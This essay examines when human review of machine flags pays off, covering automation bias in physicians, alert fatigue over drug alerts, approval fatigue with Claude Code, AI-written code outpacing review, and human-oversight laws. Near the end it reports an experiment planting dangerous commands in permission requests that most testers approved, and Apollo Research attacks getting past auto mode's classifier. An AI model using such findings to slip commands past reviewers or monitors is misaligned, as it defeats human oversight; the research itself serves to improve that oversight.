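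Even when review is a waste of money, acting without it may be worse than not acting at all. With a harm of 100, acting on every flag causes an expected harm of 5 per flag. If acting on a correct flag does less than about 5.3 worth of good, ignoring the flags altogether is better. The designers can also look for a better rule, a better reviewer or a less harmful action.

The average error rate can also mislead. Suppose nine flags in ten are wrong 1% of the time and the rest, perhaps those on surnames and place names, are wrong 41% of the time, for an average of 5%. If each wrong flag does 10 in harm, reviewing every flag loses money, but a perfect reviewer who read only the error-prone tenth would prevent 4.1 in harm per review at a cost of 2.

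The formula also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct flag. If they do so *v* of the time and each such mistake costs *L*, the condition becomes

*s* × *q* × *H* − *v* × (1 − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

When *H* and *L* are both 100, a reviewer who overturns every wrong flag but also 4% of the correct ones prevents a net harm of only 1.2 per review, which is less than the review costs.

The arithmetic is easy, but organisations seldom know *s*. They tend to assume that a competent person who sees an error will notice it.

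### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Researchers can detect it only in cases where the machine is wrong and the person would have been right alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches medical texts and cites them, and rated whether each citation supported that answer before deciding whether to change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

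In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Physicians who started out wrong were also more likely to adopt CORA's correct answer when they saw support for it in the citations (77%, compared with 34% when they didn't).

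The physicians judged the support themselves, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the citations generously, so the citations may not have caused the change of mind. The 35% is also very uncertain because it comes from only 23 cases (95% confidence interval 17% to 53%).

We can also estimate *s* from the published counts. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician's final answer was right in 31 of those, or 34%. The reviewer who catches a third of errors is therefore realistic, even among specialists who have just had to assess the evidence source by source. In many of the other cases the physician hadn't known the answer either, which is a different problem from automation bias but just as bad for a check that relies on a person to find mistakes.

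Pathologists in another experiment estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. AI advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026). In 29 of these the advice corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of all 560 assessments. That total includes assessments where the advice was correct, so the risk when it is wrong must be higher. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, though the pathologists' estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed.

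A larger trial looks more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and just 12 of those met a strict definition of adopting the AI's error. The rate is low mainly because the model was wrong in only 120 observations. But the 12 cases are still only a tenth of those 120, so most of the model's mistakes evidently didn't turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

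Explaining the machine's output to reviewers doesn't reliably stop its errors from misleading them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

### Alert fatigue

People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss nearly everything a machine flags. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact or when a patient's record lists an allergy. Doctors see so many of these warnings that they may stop reading them, which is called alert fatigue.

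O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts on average. Their preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, hadn't yet been peer reviewed. Clinicians can override allergy alerts even more often. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 of them in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%.

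A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless, since most of the alerts may be useless. A doctor may also override an alert and then act on it, for example by ordering a heart test, as *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out. The allergy data are more worrying, because the severity of the recorded reaction hardly affected the override rate. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. Nearly all the serious alerts may have been wrong too, but the figures would be the same if clinicians had stopped reading the alerts.

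Somebody has to examine individual overrides to find out whether they were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes such an audit for interaction alerts in primary care between 2009 and 2011. Reviewers examined eight random overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Because the audit covered only the most frequent overriders, the figure can't be applied to all providers. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across studies.

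In both automation bias and alert fatigue, which seem like opposites, the reviewer gives the same answer almost regardless of the item. Low precision probably encourages this habit. When ten out of eleven flags are wrong, as in the invented forum, a moderator who dismisses every flag is right most of the time and finishes sooner.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

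That approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review commands, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them if 97% were safe. Their response to the plans that the agent proposes before starting work is more informative. Users reject 39% of these plans, which suggests that they do read when the decision seems to matter, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

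Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured *s* directly. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with the agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

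Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%) and allowed 116. The testers had caught only six of those 116, so if people had reviewed just the commands auto mode allowed, they would have caught about 5% of the remaining dangerous ones. At a cost of 2 per review, that would be worthwhile only if the expected harm from each allowed command were above about 39 in the same units.

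Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because an agent that asks fewer questions is more pleasant to use. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and 13.6% leaves a lot of room for improvement.

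Constant approval requests can also lead people to switch the review off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off altogether, though the users were still nominally in charge of the agent.

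### More code than reviewers can read

Even attentive reviewers have limited time. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

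Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Developers don't seem to have just split the same work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
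| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers did a fair amount of extra work that these percentages don't show. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number with written comments from a person rose by about two-thirds. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

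The company's chosen measure showed only the success. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing human reviews would have caught little, or the automated reviews caught the same problems. But He and colleagues note that these measures can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some harm to quality.

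The study covers one company with an unlimited AI budget, and developers chose for themselves when to start using the tools. Open-source projects show a milder version of the pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 AI-related code repositories and found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific accounts probably explain most of it. The rate was below 30% for accounts that run fleets of agents. Those operators' rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the shortfall.

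He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. If nobody decides this, reviewers will save their limited attention by approving some changes without reading them.

### Laws that require human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to supervise them. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He argues that the policies depend on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people often accept an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice.

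Green thinks this makes the policies harmful as well as weak. A government agency can adopt a faulty system and reassure the public by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When the system goes wrong, the blame falls on that official, who may have had two minutes per case and no say in the design. He also considers a right to appeal a weak protection, since it comes after the decision. He proposes institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human review works.

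Later experiments support his premise more than they contradict it. Chanda's physicians did better with the system than without it, but caught only a third of its mistakes. A law that only required a physician to confirm each answer would be much less safe than it sounds.

Institutional oversight can fail too. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt after receiving a proposal that didn't mention averaging. Green's version would be more likely to work because it includes public review, but it would still depend on the agency describing its own system honestly.

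The European Union's AI Act takes a position somewhere between the policies that Green criticises and his alternative. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the rule on human oversight, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

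- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Its closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Two people who each independently caught a third of errors would together catch 56%, but the second would add very little if the same misleading resemblance fooled both.

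The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is the least convincing part. The physicians who used CORA had to assess every citation before giving a final answer, a stronger measure than a warning in a manual, and they still gave up correct answers. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, the Act doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Even if a provider writes good instructions, the employer decides how many cases each reviewer handles in an hour.

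None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Even then, a scheme like Robodebt might fall outside Article 14, because the Act regulates AI systems and Robodebt's averaging was ordinary arithmetic.

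### Designing the review

Reviewers need information that the rule didn't have, such as the payslips that compliance officers could get hold of before Robodebt.

Clinicians may accept drug alerts more often when the alerts use information specific to the patient, such as their genes. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 genetic alerts, or 63%. The rate was roughly 20% for the interaction alerts that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. The two kinds of alert differ in other ways, so genetic information may not explain the whole gap. Clinicians overrode 60% of the genetic alerts for patients who had taken a similar painkiller before, perhaps because they knew the patient had tolerated it.

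The extra information should also come from somewhere other than the evidence the machine gives for its answer. Physicians checked CORA using citations that CORA had chosen. A payslip is more independent, because it comes from an employer who has no stake in whether the averaging was correct.

Making an action reversible reduces *H*, which is often easier than finding better reviewers. In the worked example, an undo button that cut the harm of a wrong flag from 100 to 10 would make review unnecessary at a 5% error rate. Wikipedia editors can easily restore a removed citation, but the Pentagon's staff often had only screenshots of the pages they took down. An undo button helps only if someone notices the error, so the system still needs to notify the person affected.

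When a reviewer decides that a flagged item is fine, the system should record that decision. RetractionBot has an "intentional" mark for this, so editors don't have to review the same citation twice. Without such a record, the allergy alerts averaged 11 per patient across just 9,111 patients, many of whom may have already taken the drug safely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* proposes using records of drugs that patients have tolerated to find the false alerts.

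Exceptions should be narrow, though. A note that one patient tolerates one drug is safe, but a Claude Code rule that allows any Python program is not, because a Python program can do almost anything.

Whoever runs the check has to measure whether it achieves its purpose, not just count flags or approvals. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review measured what happened to patients. A hospital could learn from the rest how often doctors clicked "override" but not whether the alerts prevented harm. The software company that doubled its pull requests had the same problem, and so did the RetractoBot trial, which measured the number of citations but not their content.

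Measuring whether a check serves its purpose includes auditing the items it passed, and nothing can replace that audit when a miss would do serious harm. Reviewers need auditing as well. A hospital or software company could copy Anthropic's method and slip a few known errors into the queue to measure *s*. If reviewers catch 14% of them, adding more reviewers of the same kind is unlikely to help much. Giving each reviewer fewer items might help, since the testers caught over three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as late in one.

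Finally, someone needs the authority to stop the system and a reason to use that authority. RetractionBot had an off switch, and it stopped running after it began tagging sound reviews. Ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time, but its savings were already in the budget. Agreeing on the conditions beforehand can make stopping easier. For example, the system could pause if an audit finds that more than 5% of its flags are wrong. RetractionBot was inactive for five years, which suggests that the plan should also name the person who will repair the system.

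### Where full automation is better

RetractoBot sent 246,749 emails for its trial. Checking each one for a minute would have taken a person more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work. A wrong email wastes about a minute of its recipient's time, so review would have taken at least as much time as it saved, even if every email had been wrong.

Automation is also better when the person makes the result worse. In Chanda's study, CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions, while the physicians' final answers were right in 608. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's mistakes but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where CORA had been right. In this experiment, CORA used Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the best model available in 2026.

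*AI Consilium* cites three randomised trials with similar results. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. In the other two, AI helped physicians, but physicians using AI didn't reliably outperform AI alone.

The trials used written cases and exam questions, where somebody had already gathered the relevant facts and there was one best answer. A real patient may leave out an important symptom, which a physician can ask about or notice. So the trials are a good reason not to add a doctor merely to confirm a model's answer to a written question, but a weak reason to remove doctors from clinics. They also give little guidance on who should be responsible for a mistake, which patients may care about even when the machine is more accurate.

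Dangerous commands are perhaps the clearest case for automating the approval itself, because the decisions are frequent, most are trivial, and the automated check, auto mode, caught more than six times as many planted commands as people did. But when Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples designed to get past it, it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

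Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, it goes back to asking for approval. People therefore have fewer requests to review, and those requests are more questionable. The experiment didn't test whether people would read these more carefully than a long series of routine prompts.
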